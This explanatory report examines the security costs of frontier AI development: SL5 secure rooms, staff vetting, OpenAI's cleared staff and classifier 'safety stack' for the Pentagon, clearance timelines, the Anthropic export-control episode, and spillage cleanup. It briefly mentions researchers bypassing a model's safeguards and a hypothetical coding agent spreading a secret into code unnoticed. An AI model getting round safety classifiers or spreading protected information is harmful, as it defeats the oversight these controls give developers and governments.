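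The network in a Red Zone isn't connected to the internet. An engineer who wants a software library from outside has to wait while the company holds it in a separate staging area and screens it for hidden attacks. The company also screens training data, test questions, images and configuration files this way. A file flagged by the automated screening stays in quarantine, and a person may have to review it.

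Work in the Weight Enclaves is slower still because nobody may write and run code interactively there. Engineers have to finish testing a program and get it cryptographically signed before it can run next to the weights, so they can't fix a bug by trying small changes on the spot. The wider Red Zone network is more flexible, and researchers can run unreviewed experiments there in confined environments.

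AI coding tools usually run on outside servers, so they don't work in a secure room unless someone installs a copy there. On an SL5 network this is mostly a matter of setup, since Thiergart and colleagues expect the company to run its own models inside the network and use them to automate research. It is harder in a government SCIF, where the tool would need approval to run on a classified system. Until it was approved, the company's cleared staff would have to work without the product their employer sells. They would also have no web search when turning a threat report into instructions for uncleared engineers.

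### Two people at all times

Under the draft, only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". If this means around the clock, the room needs two people for 168 hours a week, or 336 person-hours. A full-time employee might cover 36 hours a week after leave and training, so a single room would need more than nine. A company with one room at each of two data centers and a research office would need 28. At an assumed $200,000 each, ten employees would cost $2 million a year, about twice the one-time cost of building the small reading room.

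The rule could also mean that two people must be present whenever anyone is inside. The draft requires motion sensors in the room, which would be of little use if the room were never empty. On this reading, an office that closes at night might need no extra staff, because two SenL-5 researchers at their desks would satisfy the rule, but a data center that needs technicians at all hours would still need the full rota.

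Anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers, also needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time they are inside, and the company must log what they do. A technician who spends five eight-hour days replacing cooling pumps would therefore take up 40 hours of a SenL-5 employee's time.

The entry rule could burden researchers most. Every desk with access to the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone, so each researcher who uses the network needs either SenL-5 status or a constant escort. SenL-5 is meant for the custodians of the weights, but it could end up covering most of the research staff. The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening* refers instead to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. If the Task Force changed the entry rule in the same way, far fewer people would need SenL-5 status.

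The number also depends on what the company wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues would apply only some of the SCIF rules, and which ones depends on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage, misbehaving models and theft of research ideas. A company can keep weights on a few guarded machines, but research ideas are harder to confine because, according to a RAND report, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Protecting these ideas properly would mean moving much of the company's daily work into secure rooms.

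### Why accept the burden

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. They expect the value of such a company's most valuable models to come increasingly from internal research rather than sales to customers. Other states would have strong reasons to steal those models or sabotage the work. A company could also disconnect its research network from the internet more easily if customers didn't need to reach the models on it.

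The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and to have that option by 2028 or 2029. If a secure room takes one to two years to build, the company must start well before it decides to switch. AI chips need even more lead time because manufacturers must design some security features into the silicon. The Task Force's *Open Questions* includes whether suitable chips will be available in time.

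The draft is therefore partly an argument for preparing early. A developer could build the rooms and vet some staff now, then work normally until the threat justified the stricter rules. The rooms would cost little compared with a large data center, but the company would have to choose its sites and wall designs while both the SL5 draft and the government's specifications were still changing. Some developers seem willing to explore the idea. According to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is coordinating with them to build prototypes of mock SL5 data centers.

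Spangler and Adler's criticism of SCIFs is a reason to be cautious about copying the rules for them. They argue that agencies now apply ICD 705 as a checklist, although it requires officials to weigh the threats at each site, and that this overprotects some rooms and underprotects others. They want the government to reconsider how the directive fits with NSA 94-106, the shielding standard that the SL5 draft uses for its server cabinets. Thiergart and colleagues leave companies some choice about which rules to apply, and they invite evidence that would change the requirements. But a company that approves its own rooms could use that choice to drop the rules it finds most inconvenient.

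The isolation could also rule out some research. Each Weight Enclave must stay within one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these rules may make it infeasible to train a model across distant data centers. They aren't sure that even several layers of encryption could protect a long-distance connection from a capable state, so they have left the question open.

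### Whether private vetting can suffice

Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but don't know whether that is strong enough. A company can check a candidate's disclosures and interview former colleagues, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files for evidence that the candidate has been meeting a foreign spy. Because private vetting may miss a determined infiltrator, Thiergart and colleagues consider it especially important to require two people's approval for sensitive operations, which adds to the staffing burden.

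Under the later text on screening, companies could either use the private levels without government participation or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and approves the staff. The Task Force thinks the partnership gives stronger assurance, though it might require new legislation and would bring back some of the delays of ordinary clearances.

An intermediate arrangement would keep the private levels but have the government share information. Gekker and colleagues want the NSA's AI Security Center to help by sharing information, and they also recommend that developers hire facility security officers who understand how the government decides on clearances. Their recommendations are not quite independent support for the SL5 draft, since its acknowledgments include Gekker and another Irregular employee.

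Sharing information about individuals would be difficult. Suppose an agency knows from a secret source that a job candidate is working for a foreign service. It could warn the company's cleared security chief, who would refuse the candidate SenL-5 status. But the chief couldn't explain the refusal to the research manager who wanted to hire the candidate, and the candidate couldn't point out a mistake. The agency could give a vaguer warning to someone without a clearance, but the company might reject an innocent person or ignore a warning it couldn't judge. To receive the full warning, the company would need cleared staff and an accredited room, even though the private levels were meant to work without either.

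## OpenAI's cleared staff for the Pentagon's classified network

Only the government can give a company's staff access to a classified network, although the company can vet them for its own secure rooms. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on such a network and to supply cleared staff. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, mentions "forward-deployed" engineers, who will help the government use the models, and safety and alignment researchers, who will be "in the loop".

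### What the cleared staff are for

According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, its engineers decide with defense and intelligence customers what to build, write the software around the model, and keep it running. They also report what they learn to the company's research and product teams. The job involves up to 50% travel and pays $145,800 to $280,000 plus equity. The advertisement lists an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access among the qualifications, but it covers government customers in general, so some of these engineers may never work on the classified network.

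The researchers' job has more to do with whether OpenAI can trust that its limits are being followed. The company set three limits on the Pentagon's use of its models: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce them, it runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. But classifiers make mistakes, so someone has to read a flagged request to tell whether it was flagged correctly, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance.

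OpenAI hasn't explained what "in the loop" means. The researchers might read flagged conversations every day, or they might meet officials a few times a year to review summary statistics. Need-to-know rules could limit what they see in either case, because the Pentagon decides whether a researcher's task requires seeing the prompts from a particular operation. If it decided that the task didn't, the researcher wouldn't see them, and nothing OpenAI has published would clearly entitle the company to access. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it could do so only if it learned of the breach.

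The company also hasn't published how many cleared engineers and researchers it has, their clearance levels, or how they divide their time between customers. The contract documents released so far add little on these points. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on heavily redacted documents that Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They concern a 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million over two years, which OpenAI and the Pentagon expanded in early February 2026. One version includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first told Biddle that this version was the signed one, then hours later said to disregard that answer.

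The disputed clause matters for staffing because a model that refuses fewer requests by itself leaves more to the classifiers and the people who check them. If the government's own lawyer couldn't immediately say which text was in force, outsiders have little chance of learning how many researchers check the classifiers.

In March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the service. That would probably mean more clearance work, because each agency decides who may see its own compartmented intelligence. An engineer approved for one customer would also need approval from the next.

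### Anthropic's route through Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic reached classified networks earlier than OpenAI, and with much less infrastructure of its own. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) traces its access to a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Those two companies ran the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude.

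German also explains how such platforms generally keep classified information from the model's developer. The classified documents sit in a separate, searchable library. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches the parts of the library the analyst is cleared for and passes the relevant passages to a model running on secure servers. The model writes an answer, and the system often deletes the exchange when the session ends. The developer supplies the model but doesn't need to see the question, the documents or the answer, so most of the people who need clearances work for the partner or the government.

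In February 2026, ChatGPT, unlike Claude, still lacked approval for top-secret uses, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Approval can be slow even for unclassified work. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon added OpenAI's product to its list of tools for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing.

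A developer that works through partners sees less of how its models are used. OpenAI made this argument when it announced its own agreement, saying that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was describing its competitors the day after it signed a deal that Anthropic had refused, and its claim doesn't prove that Anthropic's safeguards were worse. But the general point is sound, because a developer with no cleared staff learns that a customer has broken its policy only if the customer or the partner reports it. Faults are also harder to fix. If Claude misread a classified document, a cleared Palantir engineer would have to describe the fault to Anthropic without saying what the document was about.

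The two routes also overlap. OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud and doesn't name the provider in its account of the agreement, so the servers may well be in another company's accredited data center. At a March meeting of the committee that advises the government on industrial security rules, a speaker described how small contractors and universities can likewise do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own facilities (NISPPAC, 2026). Renting saves a developer most of the construction, but anyone who logs in still needs a clearance.

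### Clearing the company

OpenAI would normally have needed a facility clearance before putting its own employees on classified work, which requires a government sponsor, cleared executives and a security officer. The 2025 prototype contract or the later agreement could have given the Pentagon a reason to sponsor it. Foreign ownership may be the difficult part of the application for an AI developer, because large models are so expensive to develop that companies raise money all over the world.

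Applicants disclose their foreign ties on a standard government form, including whether foreign investors own 5% or more of any class of shares, whether any directors or senior managers are not US citizens, whether the company owes money to foreign lenders, and how much of its revenue comes from abroad. A developer that sells subscriptions in a hundred countries might have to answer yes several times. A yes starts a negotiation over how to keep the foreign party away from classified work, but it doesn't disqualify the company. The federal industrial security rule sets out several remedies.

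| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What changes at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares, but too few to elect a director | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified information |
| Can have a director, but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | Cleared American outside directors join the board and oversee classified work |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a limited voice; the most sensitive secrets may need extra government approval |
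| Controls the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans exercise the investor's votes, and the investor keeps mainly the financial benefits |

OpenAI's backers include the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Reuters, *OpenAI details layered protections in US defense department pact*, 2026). Nothing public shows which remedy, if any, the government required for that stake. The choice would make a large practical difference because a board resolution is a few pages long, while a security control agreement requires new directors, a permanent security committee and rules for contacts between the investor and the company.

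Even after the company has its clearance, it must report material changes in its foreign ties, so a large funding round can reopen the negotiation. If DCSA, which oversees cleared companies, is concerned about the new arrangement, it can suspend the company's eligibility for new classified contracts until the agency and the company agree on a remedy. A finance department that wants to close a deal with a Gulf investment fund in three weeks may therefore have to wait for the security officer.

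In a June plan, DCSA (2026) set a target of vetting a company and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It aims to have any remedy in place within another 45 days on average. At that pace, a developer with a complicated list of investors could hope to finish about two and a half months after submitting its paperwork. But DCSA expects to complete the computer system behind these targets only by the end of September 2027. The top executive's clearance can also take much longer, unless they already have one or the government accepts an interim decision.

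The program also needs its own administrators. OpenAI has advertised for a special programs manager at $158,000 to $225,000, and requires applicants to already have a Top Secret clearance, SCI access and a counterintelligence polygraph. Its personnel security specialist, who handles forms, briefings, visit requests and government databases, earns $126,000 to $175,000, according to OpenAI. At the midpoints, these two administrative salaries total about $340,000 a year.

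### Clearing a person

Once the company has a sponsor and a post to fill, it nominates an employee, who must almost always be a US citizen. The employee gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and any police record. Investigators check records and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then reviews the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

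ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's latest figures for employees of private companies. They cover the third quarter of fiscal 2026, from April to June.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half of the time it takes to process a clearance comes after the investigators have finished. Hiring more investigators would therefore help less than expected unless the government also found more people to make clearance decisions. These numbers look worse than earlier ones partly because the government used to report only the fastest 90% of cases and now reports all of them.

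The change in method also allows an estimate of how long the slow cases take. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the government-wide average for a Top Secret-level investigation in the same quarter as 82 days across all cases and 67 days for the fastest 90%. That implies the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone. If a company nominates five typical people, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will be in the slowest tenth. An AI researcher with relatives overseas and years of international conferences to list is presumably more likely than most to be in that group.

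These figures deserve some caution. In 2025 GAO, Congress's audit office, found the government-wide data on clearance times too unreliable to show what share of agencies met their goals. DCSA's figures for industry may be better, but they are averages and may not predict how long the five people on a company's project will wait.

For SCI access, the customer also has to accept the nomination and brief the employee, and may require a polygraph. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes between six months and more than a year. At the March NISPPAC meeting, an industry representative complained that companies had spent over a year asking the military departments to fix the SCI nomination process, without progress.

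Agencies can shorten the wait for some work by making interim decisions, which let people start after clean forms, a fingerprint check and a few of the most informative record searches. The Performance Accountability Council puts the average wait for an interim decision at 24 days for positions at the Top Secret level of vetting. According to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of workers don't have to wait for the final decision before starting. However, only about half of the agencies supplied data for that estimate, and it includes many jobs that involve no secrets. An engineer could start work at OpenAI without any government decision, but the company needs access to classified information. For SCI, the agency that controls the information decides whether interim approval is enough.

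The government keeps checking people after they receive a clearance. Until recently it reinvestigated them every several years. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and it now relies on continuous vetting, which uses ongoing automated checks of records such as arrests and debts. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. An alert doesn't necessarily end someone's access, but it can block a move to a new program until officials resolve it. A forgotten tax bill could therefore keep an engineer off the project the company hired them for. Companies have no reliable estimate of how long resolving an alert takes, and the backlog of alerts needing further investigation tripled in the third quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

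This makes people who already have clearances very attractive to employers. Within the Defense Department, transferring an existing clearance takes up to two days on average. A company that hires an engineer from a military contractor can therefore skip most of the eight months, although the new customer still has to approve any SCI access. OpenAI recruits this way, but its job listing *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* is also open to people without a clearance if the government could grant them one.

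That exception makes sense because many cleared engineers know how to install software on a classified network, but far fewer have helped train a frontier model or studied how its safeguards fail. Most people with that experience work for AI companies and have never needed a clearance. The safety researchers OpenAI has promised are therefore likely to be harder to find than the engineers, and more of them will have to go through the full clearance process.

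### Citizenship

Many of the best candidates can't start that process because they aren't citizens. The estimate that noncitizens make up a "significant portion" of America's AI experts is too vague to calculate with, and companies don't publish the citizenship of their research staff. But even generous assumptions leave few candidates. Suppose a company has 40 safety researchers and half are citizens. If a third of those are willing to go through the vetting and spend part of their week in a room without their phone, the company has six or seven candidates, and it won't be able to spare some of them from the projects they run.

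Non-citizens may become eligible for clearances later if they naturalize. But a permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and a researcher on a temporary work visa first has to become a permanent resident, so a developer could hardly plan its staffing around naturalization.

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 imposed a much broader nationality limit. The Commerce Department's directive of June 12 barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reports that this applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government didn't publish the order, so the public knows its terms mainly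 from Anthropic. It is unclear whether the ban covered permanent residents. Export rules normally treat them like citizens, but Fortune's wording would include them.

Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch off both models for everyone. It also sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). Two weeks later the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). By July 1 the government had lifted the controls on both models, though Anthropic said Mythos 5 was approved only for US organizations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

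A report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the directive. To fix a problem like that, a company would want the people who built the safeguards to run the model, reproduce the bypass and test a repair. Read strictly, the directive barred any of them who were foreign nationals from doing so. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many employees lost access or who did the work instead, so we don't know how much the directive disrupted work inside the company.

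The episode is only partial evidence about clearances, because the directive was sudden and covered whole models, while a cleared program takes months to plan and involves a few people. A non-citizen who can't read a Pentagon document can still work on the model that processes it. But the proposed clearance rule for sensitive cryptography research would be more like what happened in June, because it would take people off research they are already doing. A developer that expects such rules might want to know which employees could keep each important system running without their foreign colleagues. Compiling that list would require care, since US law restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin unless the government requires it.

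### Five posts and one departure a year

Small teams cope badly with slow replacement. Suppose a developer has five cleared posts and loses one person, or 20% of the team, each year. Finding a replacement takes a month, and a Top Secret clearance takes about eight more. Each departure therefore leaves a post empty for about nine months, so an average of 0.75 posts is vacant over the year and the team does the work of 4.25 people instead of five.

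Average staffing is less of a problem than the worst months. If each post is empty 15% of the time, independently of the others, all five people are at work only 44% of the time, and two or more posts are empty about a sixth of the time. If only one of the five posts belongs to a safety researcher, the program has no safety researcher for nearly eight weeks in an average year, not counting vacations. This would more likely happen as a single nine-month gap after several years with a safety researcher in the post.

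Hiring someone who already has a clearance would greatly shorten the vacancy. If replacement took three months, the average vacancy would fall to a quarter of a post. This is probably realistic for a deployment engineer but less so for the researcher.

The company could also clear one extra person. With six posts and the same turnover, it would have 5.1 cleared people on average. But because of the rule against stockpiling cleared employees, it would have to persuade its sponsor that covering absences is part of the work. A deputy who works on the program part-time would be easier to justify than someone cleared just in case.

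When cleared staff leave, the company also loses knowledge that an ordinary company could keep. A departing engineer normally spends the last two weeks training a successor, but if the successor's clearance arrives nine months later, the two never overlap. The departing engineer can leave notes on the classified system, but can't discuss them by phone from home, and may no longer have the access needed to discuss them at all. If nobody else at the company had approval for that program, the notes might be all the company retains.

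### Careers and colleagues

Joining the cleared staff can hurt a researcher's career. AI researchers build their reputations on papers, public code and talks, so someone who spends two years on classified deployments may have nothing to show a future employer. The duty to keep the secrets continues after they leave. Cleared staff must also report certain foreign travel and contacts, which is a nuisance in a field with so many international friendships. LawAI suggests that the government's rules on past drug use may put off others before they apply, especially in Silicon Valley. Foreign spies also take an interest in people with clearances.

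Managers without clearances also have trouble evaluating cleared staff. If a safety researcher spends 60% of their time in a SCIF, an uncleared manager can ask at the annual review whether the customer was happy but can't look at the work. The company could appoint a cleared manager, but then another senior person has to go through the clearance process, and the cleared staff start to become a separate organization with its own hierarchy.

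Getting information out is harder. OpenAI wants its cleared staff to help improve its systems, but most of the people who improve those systems presumably work outside the secure rooms. A cleared researcher might notice that the classifier wrongly blocks questions about a certain kind of ship's radar because they resemble questions about weapons. Ordinarily the researcher would send colleagues 50 blocked questions and ask them to retrain the classifier. But these questions are classified, and the Pentagon's interest in that radar may be too.

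As with the classified hacking test, unclassified stand-ins could help. The researcher could write 50 questions about a commercial radar, get the customer's security office to approve them, retrain the classifier on them, and test it on the real questions. This would probably work for simple faults, but if the researcher was the only cleared person who understood the classifier, nobody else could check whether the invented questions were good substitutes for the real ones.

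Secrecy can strain trust within the company too. Colleagues who dislike the Pentagon contract may ask the safety researchers whether the customer is respecting the limits. Even if the researchers have seen no violations, they might be unable to say so, because even the kinds of requests they check could be classified. A vague reassurance would satisfy few people, and refusing to answer would sound as if they had seen violations. OpenAI could ask the Pentagon to let it regularly publish unclassified figures, such as the number of flagged requests and how many the researchers judged to be real violations, but it hasn't published anything like this.

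### Proposals to adapt clearances for AI staff

Most of the detailed proposals aim to get AI experts into government work in an emergency, so they would help developers' ordinary programs only indirectly. LawAI recommends an expedited clearance path for these experts, with more investigative staff, greater use of interim clearances, and agencies accepting one another's clearance decisions. It also suggests considering a shorter history of drug use, or granting more waivers to low-risk people with critical skills.

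Each of these measures has a drawback. If investigators put AI experts first, other applicants wait longer, unless Congress pays for more staff. Interim clearances are riskier because they rest on partial checks. A review of the applicant's form and a fingerprint search can catch someone with a criminal record, but a foreign intelligence service would choose a recruit without one. None of the measures changes the citizenship rule, so they would speed up clearances only for people who are already eligible.

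LawAI's most ambitious idea is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods. This would ease the shortage of people who are both cleared and expert, and a developer might benefit from having reservists on its staff. But their clearances would be granted for reserve work and wouldn't automatically let them handle classified information for their employer.

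Conflict-of-interest law would also limit the reserve. Temporary government employees may serve up to 130 days a year and keep their company salary, but they commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. An OpenAI researcher with stock in the company might therefore be unable to help the government decide whether an OpenAI model was dangerous, even if nobody understood the model better. Selling the stock could cost the researcher far more than a few months of government service would pay. The government can grant waivers, but they would make people suspect that a company was judging its own product.

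Contracts avoid some of these problems. LawAI suggests that agencies keep experts on retainer or sign flexible contracts with several companies before a crisis, so that cleared people are ready when needed. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, but an agency can then order work within weeks. The contract also gives the developer a continuing reason to hold clearances. However, agencies would have to pay for people they might not use, and they might not get a good price because only a handful of companies have the relevant staff.

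A different approach would extend government vetting to people who handle sensitive AI systems but no government secrets. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to sensitive AI access as an area where companies and the government should cooperate. Similarly, the SL5 Task Force includes an optional government partnership in its private vetting levels. The government could search records closed to private employers and write new eligibility rules, perhaps admitting some foreign researchers after stricter checks instead of excluding them all.

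Such a system would have to process many more people than five. If a company wanted the government to vet 500 employees with access to model weights, and each case took as long as a Top Secret clearance does now, new hires would wait eight months to start the job they were hired for. The government would also gain a say over who may work at a private company on technology that isn't classified. Someone it rejected might lose a career in AI without learning why, so a fair scheme would need an appeals process. Appeals would add to the adjudicators' work, and adjudication is already the slowest part of getting a clearance.

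## Purdue University's deleted lecture: spillage at an open institution

A facility clearance applies to a whole institution, so it can affect people who never work on a classified contract. In 2015 Purdue University destroyed its recording of a public lecture by the journalist Barton Gellman because he had shown leaked NSA documents on screen. Newspapers and magazines had already published the documents, and the lecture had nothing to do with Purdue's research for the Pentagon. But the university held a facility clearance for that research, and its security staff decided that showing the documents had caused a spillage they had to clean up.

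### Who raised the alarm

Gellman had reported on the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. He spoke on September 24, 2015 at Dawn or Doom, a Purdue conference on technology, and the university streamed the talk live. He wrote for The Century Foundation, a think tank where he worked, that the secret slides took up perhaps five of his 90 minutes on stage. He first counted three such slides. The Century Foundation's *You Decide* later counted seven and listed where six had already appeared, the earliest in June 2013.

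During questions, an audience member asked whether the NSA had declassified the documents, and Gellman said that most were still classified. A postdoctoral research engineer then asked whether the ones he had shown that night were unclassified. "No," Gellman said. "They're classified still."

Someone reported this to the university officer responsible for protecting classified research. Gellman doesn't identify the person, but HuffPost says it was the attendee who had asked about classification. The officer consulted the Defense Security Service, a predecessor of DCSA, and Purdue wiped the video and slides from its servers. Gellman heard that the university had also considered destroying the projector he had borrowed.

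Purdue's head of communications soon told Gellman that deleting the whole video, instead of blocking the classified parts, had been "an overreaction while attempting to comply with regulations". The conference organizers didn't know about the deletion until the video was gone. Purdue University's *Purdue statement on Barton Gellman keynote speech* (2015) was less apologetic. In it, Gerry McCartney, the university's chief information officer, repeated that blocking the slides might have been better, but said Purdue had been complying with "clear federal law" and didn't have to join a speaker's "civil disobedience".

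Purdue tried to recover the video but gave up. The Century Foundation reconstructed the talk from audio recordings made by two people in the audience and published it with the slides. The deletion protected no secrets and brought the slides a good deal of publicity.

### What the clearance required

Purdue was right that publication hadn't declassified the slides. Just Security's *Bart Gellman at Purdue* cites the executive order on classification, under which an unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify anything. There can be good reasons to keep leaked information classified. After an anonymous leak, for example, foreign governments may not be sure the information is accurate, and declassifying it would confirm that it is. This argument is weaker when the documents themselves are online, and the article argues that the government probably should have declassified the published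 Snowden files.

It is less clear that Purdue had to delete anything. The manual that then governed cleared contractors mostly concerned information the government gave them for a contract, but one sentence also covered classified information "not released under a contract". Purdue apparently read that sentence as covering a guest's slides. Just Security doubts this reading, partly because it would restrict what uncleared students and professors could lawfully read and discuss. The university's own lawyer called the decision a "judgment call", which is hard to reconcile with McCartney's "clear federal law".

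Official guidance also allowed a milder response. Gellman quotes a passage that let institutions "realistically consider the potential harm" from a spill, and millions of people had already seen these slides. But Purdue had federal research money at stake, and its government representative supported the cautious reading. An AI company with a Pentagon contract would have similar reasons to delete material before questioning whether it had to.

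In Freedom to Tinker's *Classified material in the public domain* (2015), Gellman argues that the outcome was almost settled once Purdue made itself eligible for Top Secret work. He contrasts Purdue with Princeton, which doesn't let faculty do classified work on campus. Even there, two of his students who had clearances nearly dropped a course because the reading list included leaked documents. The government wouldn't tell them clearly whether reading the documents could hurt their careers.

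### The official response to a spill

Today's industrial security rule requires a company to investigate a spill, which includes checking that the information really is classified, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*. The company's final report must include the Social Security number of whoever was mainly responsible, any earlier incidents, and the reasons for concluding that a compromise did or didn't occur. The company must also have a graduated scale of penalties and say whether the person acted deliberately, negligently or as part of a pattern of carelessness.

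The rule's reporting section barely covers the technical clean-up. The *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) covers it in more detail. It was issued by CNSS, the committee that sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems. Staff first notify the owner of the information, usually the agency that classified it, and isolate the affected systems. A team then works out how the information got there, which servers it passed through, where it is now and who had access. The security officer would presumably have to ask each of those people what they read and whether they copied or repeated it.

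Clean-up can range from deleting a file to giving up the hardware. The choice depends on how secret the information is, what its owner wants, how well each method works, how much it costs, and how much it would interrupt work. If the information may have got out, the government must also assess the damage to national security. According to a training aid from DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, this is partly the job of the authority that originally classified the information. A company can therefore finish wiping its machines without knowing how serious its mistake was.

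The instruction also covers private systems whose owners have no relevant government contract, but only "to the extent practical". An uncleared startup that accidentally receives a secret would therefore have more room to negotiate than a cleared one.

### How common spills are

Spills are a routine problem at cleared companies. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025, most of them data spills. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, so there was about one violation for every 15 facilities. The true rate is probably higher, because companies reported most of the violations and can't report spills they haven't noticed.

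By the end of the fiscal year, DCSA had closed 576 of the cases, after an average of 67 days. About 60% of these took no more than 60 days, and four took over 300. The 239 cases still open had lasted about 101 days on average. These figures cover all types of violation and include the investigation and paperwork, so they don't show how long anyone's computer was out of use.

Some spills last much longer. C4ISRNET (2020) quotes a Pentagon inspector general's report on classified information that reached a contractor's internal network, a commercial cloud and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency dealt with the spill, and the information stayed unprotected on the cloud and the webmail server for almost two years.

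GAO doesn't estimate what a spill costs. According to a federal security control reproduced by STIG Viewer, the clean-up can be very time-consuming, and staff may lose access to contaminated systems in the meantime. At an AI company, this lost time could easily cost more than new hardware. If 200 engineers couldn't use the shared code for three days, the company would lose 600 working days, or $1.2 million at an assumed $2,000 per engineer per day.

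### One paragraph in a company chat

This example is hypothetical, but it uses ordinary features of office software. An agency sends an AI company a supposedly unclassified report on how hackers steal passwords, from which an official forgot to remove one Secret paragraph. An engineer at the company pastes that paragraph into a chat channel with 60 members. Two days later, the agency calls about the mistake.

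By then the paragraph is on the chat server and perhaps on 120 laptops and phones. Some members have also received it in email notifications. The company has made two nightly backups and may have locked them against changes to protect them from ransomware. Its search engine has indexed the text and may also have stored it as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Deleting the original message may not remove either.

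AI tools spread the paragraph further. An assistant that summarizes channels for people returning from vacation has reworded it in eight summaries. The assistant's logs hold both the original text and the summaries, and if another company runs the assistant, that company has logs too. A coding agent has read the channel, opened a task to fix the password system, and copied two sentences into its working notes and a code comment. Every engineer who has since updated their copy of the code has the comment on their laptop.

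The obvious search term for finding all this is classified, so pasting the paragraph into the company's search tool would create another copy in the search logs. The security officer could search for a harmless phrase from the paragraph instead, but that would miss the reworded summaries. An AI model would be better at finding those, but only if someone gave it the secret. The company would therefore need a model on an accredited system and a way to bring the suspect files to it.

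The chat system's administrators probably don't have clearances, but they could delete the message by its identification number without opening it, and cleared staff could then check that it was gone. Old backups might not need rewriting. On premises that an agency controls, the CNSS instruction generally lets staff isolate contaminated systems and postpone wiping them until the systems leave the agency's control. The owner of the information might accept a similar arrangement for backups that the company locks away and erases after 90 days, but the company would have to ask, because its data center isn't agency premises.

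A fast response matters more when agents are involved, because an agent can copy a secret into dozens of files in an hour without detecting a problem, while a person who reads it might repeat it once or twice. The safest first step would be to pause every agent that can read the channel. At a company where agents write most of the code, that could stop much of the day's work before anyone has confirmed that the paragraph is classified.

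The security officer can't make the 60 people in the channel forget the message. The officer can tell them not to repeat it, but doing so will show even those who skimmed past it that it mattered. Purdue had the same problem with a few hundred people in a lecture hall and an unknown number watching online.

### Wiping a trained model

The paragraph could also enter a model's training data if the company trains on its employees' chats, code or conversations with AI assistants. Each piece of training text slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so the model contains no file an administrator could find and delete. The official instruction was written for disks and servers, so the last column below is an inference about how its main options might apply to a model.

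| Official option | On a laptop | For trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the information | Delete the file | Remove the paragraph from the training data; the existing weights stay the same |
| Relabel the media and move it | Keep the laptop in a secure room | Treat the weights as classified and run them only on an accredited network |
| Make the information unrecoverable | Overwrite the disk | Go back to a version saved before the paragraph entered training, and train again |
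| Forfeit the media | Give up the drive | Delete every copy of the weights, including those at cloud partners |

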